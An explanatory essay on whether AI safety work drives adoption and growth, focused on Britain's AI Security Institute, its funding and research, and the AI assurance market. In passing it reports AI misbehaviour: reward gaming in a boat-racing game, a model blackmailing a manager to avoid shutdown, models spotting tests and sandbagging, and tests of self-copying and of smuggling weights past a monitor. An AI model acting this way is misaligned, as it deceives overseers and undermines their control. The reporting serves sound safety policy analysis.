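# The argument that AI safety is a precondition for adoption and growth

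## The claim that safety work is what gets AI adopted

The adoption argument holds that people will use AI widely only if they trust it, that safety work earns this trust, and that wide use brings economic growth. Governments, AI companies and some advocates of AI safety have made this argument since about 2019, and the European Union based its early case for "trustworthy AI" on the same reasoning. Safety work here means research, testing and rules that aim to stop AI systems from doing harm, and adoption means the use of AI by people, firms and public bodies in their ordinary activity.

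Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, made this claim in November 2024 at a San Francisco meeting of government AI safety institutes. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation," she said, as TIME reported. She had just assured the audience that the US institute was not a regulator and was "not in the business of stifling innovation" (Euronews, 2024).

Government ministers have since made similar arguments. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, wrote in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption and pave the way for AI to deliver prosperity". The report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, is a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after the first AI summit in 2023. The Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton, in the 2026 speech *AI Safety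 Forum*, called safety "not the brake on the AI opportunity" but "the enabler". Researchers use the argument too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* presents safety research as a way to help people embrace AI with confidence and to leave the most room for innovation.

### Terms

A system is trustworthy if it deserves its users' trust, but people can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it, as the victims of a successful fraudster do. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, urged her audience to aim for more trustworthiness. Ministers who make the adoption argument mostly talk about trust, and they tend to assume that it follows from safety work.

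Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether from people misusing AI or from AI systems themselves. Biological weapons are the standard example of misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

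Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Charlton illustrated the difficulty with a 2016 experiment in which OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it with points. The system found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting targets. It caught fire and never finished the race, but it outscored human players.

Evaluation is structured testing of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. In one evaluation Charlton described, researchers put a model in charge of an invented firm's email. The messages showed that a senior manager meant to switch the model off later that day and was hiding an affair. The model resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of the runs.

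Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a narrower definition from Bengio and colleagues, under which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible", because it confines the term to catastrophes. Others use the term more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes an AI policy practitioner who said it remains "poorly defined to date". Read literally, the term covers even a chatbot that bypasses one of its own restrictions, so an official can truthfully claim to work on loss of control while working only on misbehaving chatbots.

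Alignment also differs from control. A perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but people might also control a badly aligned one through outside safeguards, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) explains. Researchers dispute whether such safeguards could work against a highly capable system.

### Four links

The adoption argument needs four claims to be true:

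1. Distrust holds back adoption.
2. Safety work produces trust.
3. Adoption produces growth.
4. Work on catastrophic risk gets money and a hearing as part of the package.

Ministers openly state the claims about trust, use and growth. They seldom spell out the claim about catastrophic risk, which is the one that matters to people who took up the argument to prevent a catastrophe. Any of the four claims can be false even if the other three are true.

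People often use what they say they distrust. The Times Higher Education article *Onora O'Neill* repeats an example from her 2002 lectures. We may say that we don't trust hospital consultants, yet we want our operations and get cross when the hospital delays them. AI may be similar. Charlton starts from the premise that public trust in AI is low, while Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems by early 2026. Use might have grown faster with more trust, and a hospital choosing diagnostic software is in a different position from a student with a chatbot.

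Safety work can also fail to produce trust. Diners may pass over a restaurant with a spotless kitchen for a more charming one with a filthy kitchen, because they judge what they can see. Much of the safety work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) is also hidden from customers, and its results can alarm people when they come out. Charlton offered the blackmail experiment as reassurance because testers had caught the behaviour before it reached the world, but a listener could just as reasonably have come away trusting AI less.

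Using AI does not necessarily lead to growth. If an office gives everyone email, for example, people may answer faster but receive three times as many messages, and the firm may sell no more than before. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents reported that AI had improved their own productivity. This is encouraging, but it does not show that their firms' output rose, let alone their countries'.

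The claim about catastrophic risk looks the weakest of the four, because the market rewards work on the risks customers ask about. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations, which most often rated inaccuracy (74 per cent) and cybersecurity (72 per cent) as highly relevant risks. Firms will pay to reduce those risks, but no single customer has much commercial reason to pay for a test of whether a model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

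Politicians face a similar pull. Josephine Teo (2026), Singapore's digital minister, advised her region in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* to begin with "near and present dangers" such as abusive AI-generated images. She warned that if the conversation felt too theoretical, "we risk losing my colleagues' attention". Her advice may be sound tactics, but it also describes the start of dilution, the loss of attention, money or rules for catastrophic risk because "safety" has come to mean what helps products sell. Charlton saw this danger and asked policymakers not to let everyday harms and frontier risks crowd each other out.

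### Believers and users

Some people make the adoption argument because they think it is true, and others because growth-minded ministers will listen to it but not to talk of extinction. Jess Whittlestone, who advises the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, described an honest version of the second approach in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*. Whittlestone suggested that advocates sometimes take political interest in safety as fixed and design policies that reduce AI risk while "genuinely" serving another goal, but ruled out promoting safety policies under false pretences. One example was the monitoring of AI capabilities by Britain's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025), which also helps the government spot useful technology early.

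The American journalist Ezra Klein was blunter on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. He thought "We're going to slow you down" was a losing political position and preferred to demand that companies meet a standard before they release a product. For example, he suggested requiring a level of interpretability, the ability to explain how a system reaches its outputs, that no major system could meet at the time. Klein recommended this as a way to slow AI down, though a minister might hear it as quality control.

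Public texts seldom reveal whether a speaker believes that safety work gets AI adopted or is using the argument as a tactic. Either speaker could write the same sentence, and the tactical one has good reason not to explain the tactic. Ministers also speak for governments whose members hold different views, and many people believe the argument a little and also find it convenient. Speakers' choices are more revealing when safety and growth conflict, because a person who cares mainly about catastrophe will then accept slower growth.

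### Brakes, aircraft and sofas

Speakers often sum up the argument by comparing safety to brakes. In *AI Governance* (2026), Suraj Srinivasan told a webinar that "the fastest cars need the best brakes", and in Ivey Business School's *In the AI race the best brakes win* (2026), Hubert Pun used Formula 1 racing to make the point to company boards. The comparison dates back to at least 1942, when the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

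Schumpeter used the line to defend patents, trade secrets, long contracts and even some price-fixing, not safety measures. He argued that firms would not risk money on new things without some protection from competitors. It is hard to know whether today's speakers took the line from him or met it as a proverb. His use of it is a useful warning that a restraint that supposedly speeds up the whole economy may in practice protect the firms already in front.

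The brake comparison assumes a driver who controls the brake, would be hurt in a crash, and knows from practice that the brake works. But an AI company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, and losing control of an AI means that the brake no longer works. Srinivasan also said that adoption is growing faster than anyone can work out which brakes AI needs, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that missing brakes hold adoption back.

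Teo compares AI to aviation, telling foreign counterparts that Singapore makes no aircraft but could not run a thriving air hub without caring how others build, maintain and direct them. Charlton points out that nobody lets an aircraft fly without an airworthiness certificate. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites Boeing and Airbus as rivals that share safety information.

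Aviation certificates, however, are compulsory. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper, claimed that well-designed regulation can speed adoption. The aviation comparison fits that claim well, but it fits Raimondo's institute and Charlton's much less well because neither is a regulator. Aviation also became safe partly by investigating crashes and fixing their causes. That method works only if the industry can survive its crashes, and an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to investigate it.

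Teo also makes a comparison with furniture. IKEA tests a sofa by having it jumped on perhaps 25,000 times, so parents don't need to test it at home. The comparison depends on the product behaving the same way in the test and in the living room. Sofas do, but Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release.

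### The case that safety and growth trade off

Even supporters of the adoption argument admit some tension between speed and safety. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*, Mathias Cormann, head of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said that powerful AI tools would struggle to spread without public trust, but also that markets reward speed while governments must manage risk. The opposing view is that growth and danger come from the same technology, so a society that wants less danger must accept less growth.

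The Stanford economist Charles Jones turned this view into a small model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Each year it runs, consumption grows at a rate g of 10 per cent, compared with the 2 per cent Americans are used to, and the AI has a probability δ of killing everyone. Jones tries 1 and 2 per cent for δ, and says he made both figures up. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches g/δ. For Americans today that value is about six, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption about $40,000.

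With a 2 per cent risk, g/δ is 5, which is below six, so the best choice is never to switch the AI on. With a 1 per cent risk, the ratio is 10, and the best choice depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare (log utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, when it would be 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

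Jones also considers a one-off gamble. With the same coefficient of 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only about 7 per cent. The figure rises to about 30 per cent if AI also halves the death rate, because longer lives directly offset lost lives.

The model does not refute the adoption argument, because nobody in it distrusts AI and the only way to reduce the danger is to use AI less. Jones notes that he left out spending on safety, which might lower the risk, and that it may be best to delay until it has. But delay slows growth, so safety and growth still conflict whenever safety work takes time. Charlton claims only that the trade-off between regulation and innovation is "smaller than you might think" at this stage of AI's development. That is plausible for a test that makes a product more accurate, but much less so for a decision to hold back a powerful AI model for a year,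 because the losses are visible at once and the benefit is that a disaster doesn't happen.

Other economic arguments for safety do not depend on whether trust affects adoption. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million value that American policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios Jones examines, it is justified to spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even if future generations are given no weight. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, makes a more political case for British rules by comparing AI with the banks before 2008, when light regulation looked good for growth until the crash.

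### Four signs of whether catastrophic risk stayed on the agenda

Whether the adoption argument is true is a separate question from whether it kept catastrophic risk on government agendas. Evidence on the second question includes the money and staff assigned to those risks and the written remit, the official statement of what a body is for. A safety institute's total budget is weak evidence by itself, because it can rise while the share for loss of control or biological misuse falls. Including a risk in the remit is easy, but staff rely on that wording when they defend a project, and somebody has to decide to delete it.

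The third sign is laws that require a company to test a model, report a danger or hold back a release. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law.

The last sign is what officials say and do when a danger appears, such as a new model with an alarming ability. A government that has funded safety work for years under the adoption argument may have experts who can tell ministers what is happening and what to do. But the argument also gives ministers a motive to keep quiet, because a public warning may damage the trust they have promised to build.

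None of these signs is conclusive. Whittlestone lists changes of government, competing priorities and a stronger sense of international competition among the possible reasons why political interest in AI safety fell after 2023. Any of these could have led to a smaller budget or a narrower remit, whatever argument the advocates had used.

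## Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Between January 2025 and February 2026, British ministers repeatedly used the adoption argument in announcements about AISI. AISI's scientists meanwhile continued to study biological weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the government began funding this work from its money for AI and growth.

### Safety in a plan for growth

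In January 2025 the technology investor Matt Clifford completed the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* for Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology. Most of its 50 recommendations concern data centres, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030.

He began with strengths Britain already had, calling them "crucial prerequisites" for making the most of AI. They were its researchers and start-ups, the frontier AI companies with offices in London, its "leadership on AI safety and governance via the AI Safety Institute", and its flexible approach to regulation. Without them, he wrote, the plan's ambition "would not be credible".

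This is a weaker statement of the adoption argument than it looks, because Clifford's prerequisite was leadership in AI safety, and a country can lead a field that has solved few of its problems. His reasons for expanding AISI were also about leadership: it was the first safety institute to test frontier models before their release, it gave Britain influence abroad, and it attracted good researchers. He also mentioned trust, but apparently meant the trust AISI had built with the companies whose models it tests.

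Six recommendations later, in discussing AI assurance (the checking of AI systems, often by independent firms), Clifford claimed that trust leads to adoption. The claim fits better there because buyers can use a report on the product they are considering.

Clifford also argued that regulation and safety can drive growth, citing the British cyber security industry and the "sandboxes" in which financial start-ups try out products under a regulator's supervision. Sandboxes are weak support for the adoption argument, because much of their appeal is that they make rules less burdensome. Clifford acknowledged the tension between regulation and growth, and suggested that if existing regulators proved too cautious, the government could consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" and the power to license pilot products despite those regulators' rules.

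### A new name

A month later Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference, days after the AI summit in Paris. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, linked security to growth in its title (the Plan for Change was the Labour government's programme). According to the release, the institute would "boost public confidence in AI and drive its uptake across the economy", which would lead to growth.

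Kyle also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on problems such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. On the same day the government signed an agreement with the AI company Anthropic to explore using its Claude models in public services. The release listed the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not loss of control. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work "won't change".

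On 24 February he gave Parliament a different argument. His written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), opened with the prosperity AI could bring and continued, "None of that is possible unless we can mitigate the risks that AI presents." This argument would hold even if the public fully trusted AI, because a bad enough attack or accident would destroy that prosperity directly.

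That makes it a better argument for work on catastrophic risk than the one in the press release, because a government that cares only about confidence could stop that work once people felt confident. Read literally, Kyle's sentence is too strong, since it is true only of risks large enough to undo the gains. Britain grew rich on coal and chemicals long before it had their dangers under control, and it could presumably earn a good deal from AI before it had dealt with the risks.

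Kyle (2025) used both arguments in a letter sent the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that Britain could not seize the opportunity without mitigating the risks, and that AISI's research would also help ensure "that our people can embrace the potential of AI". He added that the new name matched "public expectations" of such a body, but gave no evidence for this.

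### Bias goes, loss of control stays

Neither the argument nor the interest in security was new. The Conservative government of Rishi Sunak had founded the institute in November 2023, and in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) it predicted that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption". The paper set out four areas for early tests:

- the use of AI by criminals and other attackers, including for weapons
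- effects on society, such as biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control

In February 2025 the government announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle told Parliament that his department handled bias elsewhere, through a Fairness Innovation Challenge and its policy on AI assurance. He ruled out work on freedom of speech even though it had never been on the 2023 list. He may have been thinking of American conservatives, some of whom associated AI safety with censorship.

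Loss of control remained one of the institute's concerns, although the press release did not mention it. In his statement to Parliament, Kyle cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report for the possibility that risks will come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He wrote that the extent of these risks was unknown but "we cannot afford to ignore them", and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them. He repeated the passage almost word for word in his letter to Onwurah. Ministers may have preferred to keep the more alarming risk for a specialist audience, or someone may have noticed the omission in the ten days between the press release and the statement.

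The meaning of "security" had also changed. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and disruption, and AI safety as preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, most of the renamed institute's work is still safety. Kyle used "security" in the sense of policing and military defence, but stretched it to include harm that a model causes by itself.

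The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, opens with growth and the need to address security risks in order to "build public trust and ensure safe adoption". A few pages later, it warns that models "may increasingly be able to autonomously cause catastrophic harms". It lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, science that could be used for weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence over people. The list does not mention bias, discrimination or privacy.

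The agenda also describes how the autonomous systems team tests for abilities that could lead to a failure of control, such as a model copying itself across the internet. The team breaks each one down into smaller abilities and builds tests for those, often with imitation websites and networks. It wrote 50 tasks for self-copying. In one test, a model has to smuggle out another model's weights, the numbers that make it up, while doing a legitimate job and without a second AI system noticing. A model that passes one task may still be far from escaping, but the team can see which of the necessary abilities it already has.

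This is nearly the opposite of the dilution that the adoption argument seems to encourage. Customers and voters encounter biased software when they apply for jobs or loans, for instance, but very few will ever encounter a model that copies itself. If ministers had designed AISI mainly to make people comfortable with AI, they would probably have kept the work on bias and dropped the rest. National security concerns seem to have determined what AISI studied, while ministers used the adoption argument to justify it in public.

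### The Alignment Project

The clearest use of the adoption argument came in July 2025, when AISI launched a fund for alignment research. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the fund at over £15 million. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing credits from Amazon, while private investors would back companies selling alignment tools. Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic were among the other partners.

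The government wrote that "solving alignment removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption - trust". Kyle said the fund would make AI more reliable and trustworthy, and better able to deliver growth, public services and skilled jobs. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that a smaller AISI programme, the £5 million Challenge Fund for research on misuse and on protecting critical systems, was also meant to build public confidence and increase adoption.

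In the same release, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, gave different reasons from Kyle's. He warned that highly capable, misaligned systems "could act in ways beyond our ability to control, with profound global implications", and that alignment research was not keeping up with AI development. Irving mentioned neither growth nor adoption. He did hope for AI that serves humanity "in ways we can trust", but he seems to have meant AI that deserves trust.

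The contrast is only partial, and a minister and a scientist can agree to fund the same research for different reasons. Kyle also spoke of protecting the public from the most serious risks, and the unsigned part of the release included a warning that current control methods would probably not be enough for more capable systems.

Irving and the ministers would find it harder to agree on what to do if the research failed. Irving's reasoning implies that a country should then be wary of handing important work to highly capable systems. On the ministers' reasoning, the problem is low adoption, so anything that raised trust would help, including a good advertising campaign. Nobody had to choose between these views over the Alignment Project, because no company had to delay a product for it.

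The claim that alignment removes the barrier of trust is strongest for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. A firm won't let an agent pay its suppliers if the agent might do something else with the money, so better alignment could lead fairly directly to more use. The claim is weaker for other kinds of distrust. Alignment does little for someone who fears losing their job to AI, since a perfectly aligned system would do exactly what the employer wanted. The claim also depends on alignment being solved, which may take many years, and £15 million pays for only some research on the problem.

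Ministers still repeated the argument. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had chosen its first 60 projects, from eight countries. The UK government announced this at the AI summit in India, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Narayan, the AI minister, called trust "one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption" and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, said that Britain's safety foundations meant the country could "start to realise the benefits".

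The warning was milder this time. The government wrote that models people could not easily predict or control "could pose challenges for global safety and governance". Irving did not appear in the release, and Mia Glaese, a vice-president of OpenAI, was the one who explained why alignment was hard.

AISI gave its own account in the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications had come in from 466 institutions, and AISI had shortlisted 101 of them. Its staff wrote about human oversight and about methods that might stop working as systems improve, and did not present alignment as a way to increase adoption. They described three of the projects:

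- LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their questions is how designers might shape a system's behaviour by choosing what it remembers and what it forgets.
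- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. With today's optimisers it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Theirs should follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

It seems very unlikely that any of the three will change a company's mind about buying AI in the next year or two. They fit Irving's reasons much better than Narayan's. This is good news for anyone worried about loss of control, because the ministers' reasons do not seem to have pushed the grants towards easier, more saleable work.

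### Money, staff and published research

The government's description of AISI's budget doesn't quite match its figures. In a footnote to its research spending plans, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), said the money would "maintain current operations". The plans gave AISI £66 million for 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the four following years, a cash cut of 9 per cent. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, the last £60 million will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26.

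Three months later, the UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), described the same £240 million as backing for AISI to expand its work. It also called safe and trusted AI "a precondition for growth and public service transformation". The government made this statement, one of its strongest in support of the adoption argument, while planning to spend slightly less each year on the institute at the centre of that argument.

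The renaming's effect on the budget is less clear. In 2023 the UK government put an initial £100 million into AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce. It also promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The government did not state the annual amount, so there is no exact figure to compare with the £66 million.

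Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million came out of £2 billion for carrying out the AI Opportunities Action Plan. This is some of the best evidence in Britain for the claim that work on catastrophic risk gets funded as part of a plan for economic growth, since the money covered research on self-copying models. But an earlier government had already promised steady funding, with much less talk of growth, so the adoption argument may only have protected money that AISI would have received anyway. Protecting it through a change of government and a tight budget would still be an achievement.

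More money went to growth. The new Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, received up to £500 million, about twice what AISI will get over four years. DSIT's table gives a single total for AISI, without separating loss of control or biological weapons from fraud, so the share going to catastrophic risk is unknown.

The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers in early 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. It had more than 30 by May 2024 and over 100 by January 2026, after it had been renamed the AI Security Institute. Growth on this scale was planned before the name change, so the renaming explains little of the increase, but it clearly did not stop the institute from hiring.

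AISI's published work grew too. In November 2024, *Our First Year* (Ilott and Leung) reported tests of 16 models and the release of Inspect, a free tool that other governments and AI companies use to run evaluations. A year later, *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported tests of more than 30. By then AISI had also built methods for detecting models that deliberately perform badly in tests, and had published its first paper in the journal *Science*, a study of how AI persuades people, with over 76,000 participants. According to the government's progress report, AISI had ten papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025.

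The institute's most public product was the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which drew on two years of tests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* led with an improvement in safeguards. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, though they still found a way around the rules of every system they tested.

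AI's abilities had also grown quickly. Models completed about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from under 9 per cent in 2023. The length of some cyber tasks they could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI saw early signs of abilities related to autonomy, though only in controlled experiments.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the government published this evidence partly to "build trust". It also lists "potential loss of control" among the risks that the Alignment Project was meant to reduce. Publishing both the good and the bad results was honest, though the bad ones may have made trust harder to build.

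A more basic difficulty with using AISI to win public trust is that customers can know it tested a model without knowing what it found. Ilott and Leung wrote that its tests are not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a model as safe, and that it can't publish all its results because many are sensitive. These are sensible rules for a laboratory that studies weapons. AISI may well make models safer by telling companies about the weaknesses it finds, but the public has to take most of that on faith.

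The government seemed to have little interest in whether the public trusted AI. DSIT's annual report (2026) placed AISI under an outcome called "technology you can trust", but the only key indicator for that outcome was the percentage of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. DSIT had an indicator for business adoption of AI, but none for trust in AI. If it had really thought a lack of trust was holding back adoption, it would presumably have wanted to measure both.

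By then the argument had become fairly routine. When asked in a parliamentary question whether the government's modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, Narayan replied in part that AISI worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### The objection to the turn towards security

Some critics objected to the new institute's focus on security. One was Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Khlaaf saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards the use of frontier AI in defence, at a time when AI companies were offering their models to armed forces and intelligence agencies.

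Khlaaf argued that such models would endanger national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses and extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that AISI would give them "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security and so clear them for use too early, and wanted independent testing that was separate from industry partnerships.

Khlaaf's prediction about defence went further than what the government had announced. Kyle had described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI, and AISI's refusal to certify models offers some protection against the misuse of its name. Still, a ministry that wants to buy a model could cite AISI's tests of it, and few outsiders could check the results.

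The point about independence is stronger. The government announced its agreement with Anthropic in the same press release as the new name, although AISI tests Anthropic's models. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic later supported the Alignment Project. AISI also had no legal right to examine a model, so it depended on the companies' goodwill. In January 2025 ministers were still promising binding rules for the leading developers and a permanent footing for the institute (UK Parliament, 2025). When the minister Feryal Clark was asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, she began her answer by calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

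Close ties with companies let AISI test models before release and tell developers what to fix, which a hostile inspector might find difficult. But they also give AISI reasons to avoid a public quarrel with those companies, and these reasons get stronger if its ministers are counting on the same companies for growth.

A related complaint is that the focus on weapons and crime drew attention away from the harms that AI does to ordinary people. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, had in effect already answered this in the press release of 14 February, saying that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". The early tests mostly support his claim. In April 2024 AISI tested publicly available models for cyber and chemical or biological risks, the strength of their safeguards, and autonomy.

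The institute's founding paper gave bias, privacy and discrimination the same standing as loss of control. The institute acted on this in early 2024, when it hired the Oxford neuroscientist Chris Summerfield to lead its research on societal impacts. In November of that year, Ilott and Leung still listed effects on society among its tests.

Some of that work continued under the new name, including the persuasion study in *Science*, and the criminal misuse team deals with ordinary harms such as fraud. The main loss was the plan to test frontier models for bias. Kyle's replacement for that plan, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, funds remedies for bias and discrimination. That may be worthwhile, but it is different from examining a new model before millions of people use it.

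## Assurance, audit and insurance as businesses

AISI does not certify any AI model as safe, so a hospital or bank that wants reassurance about a product has to get it elsewhere. British ministers hope that private AI assurance firms will sell it. These firms' business is based on the adoption argument, since their customers pay for safety checks in order to use AI with confidence.

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk took up the same idea. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that studies risks from advanced AI, put it to the new Labour government in July 2024 in the Social Market Foundation's *Assuring growth* (2024). The foundation's press release included the line "Assurance leads to trust, trust leads to adoption, and adoption leads to innovation." Gina Raimondo said almost the same thing in San Francisco four months later. The paper forecast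 a world market for AI assurance of $276 billion by 2030. That figure covers alignment, security, auditing, authentication and risk management, so much of the money could go to products that have little to do with preventing catastrophe.

### What an assurance firm does for one buyer

In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and software compares their faces with a watchlist. British police outsourced independent tests of its accuracy and bias to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's measurement institute, which subcontracted a private company, as Karner, Knack and colleagues report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (2026). An assurance firm working for such a buyer would go through roughly these steps:

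1. The firm and the police agree on the question: which software, in what kind of street, with how long a watchlist, and how many wrong alerts would be too many.
2. The firm asks for access. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists what an assurer may need, including the training data, the algorithm and its parameters, records of updates, and documents on who manages the system. Some jobs require the inner workings and others only the paperwork.
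3. The testers try the system out. Volunteers of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups walk past the cameras, and the testers count how often the software misses someone on the list and how often it flags someone who isn't.
4. The firm looks at the people around the software: whether an officer checks each alert before stopping anybody, for instance, and who may change the settings.
5. The firm reports its findings and the conditions under which they hold. The police decide what to do, and ideally pay for another test after a major update.

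Tony Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (2023), an NPL study for the police, shows how testing can help a buyer. The software gives each comparison a score, and the police choose the score above which it raises an alert. Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups when this threshold was 0.6. At lower settings, the software wrongly flagged Black people more often than others. A police force can use this result by forbidding officers to set the threshold below 0.6.

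Getting information from suppliers is often the hardest part of assurance. DSIT found that suppliers hold it back because they want to protect commercial secrets, want to get on with selling, or don't know what an assurer needs. Some buyers avoid the problem by doing the work themselves. Karner and colleagues describe an organisation in the British intelligence community that runs its own reviews and audits and uses outside tools only for a few specialist tasks.

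The interviews are also mixed on whether assurance speeds adoption. Several people said outside testers were critical to defence, which lacks the staff to do all its own checks. But one said colleagues in defence saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem" and valued it less than delivering something. The buyers who wanted assurance mostly wanted to know whether a product worked, whether an error could kill people, and whether the supplier's claims were true.

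### 524 firms and two forecasts

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) was the government's first survey of the market. It found 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, with about 12,570 employees and £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is roughly their sales minus what they pay other firms for supplies.

If assurance means an independent check, the industry is smaller than the total of 524 firms suggests. Of these, 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were users of AI with in-house assurance. Only 84 specialised in assurance, and they produced £360 million of the £1.01 billion. An earlier government study had found just 17 specialists in 2023. In the 2025 roadmap, DSIT also attributes a count of 161 "UK-based" firms to the same research, but does not reconcile it with the 524.

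The forecasts should be treated with more caution. Frontier Economics, which did the economic assessment for DSIT, describes its method in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market*. It assumed that the market would keep growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, which gives £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18 per cent growth a year, "even if many of the current market barriers persist".

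The consultants' estimate assumed that most of the obstacles would remain, but ministers presented it as what removing them could achieve. Peter Kyle wrote in his foreword to the 2024 report that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", and the UK government titled its press release *Ensuring trust in AI to unlock £6.5 billion over next decade*.

Ten months later, in the roadmap, the minister Feryal Clark raised the figure to £18.8 billion by 2035, "if barriers to widespread AI adoption are addressed". From the same starting point of £1.01 billion, the market would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year for eleven years. DSIT lists the economic assessment among the roadmap's sources but shows no calculation for the new figure. It does not say which barriers would have to be addressed, how far AI use would rise, or how much firms would spend on assurance.

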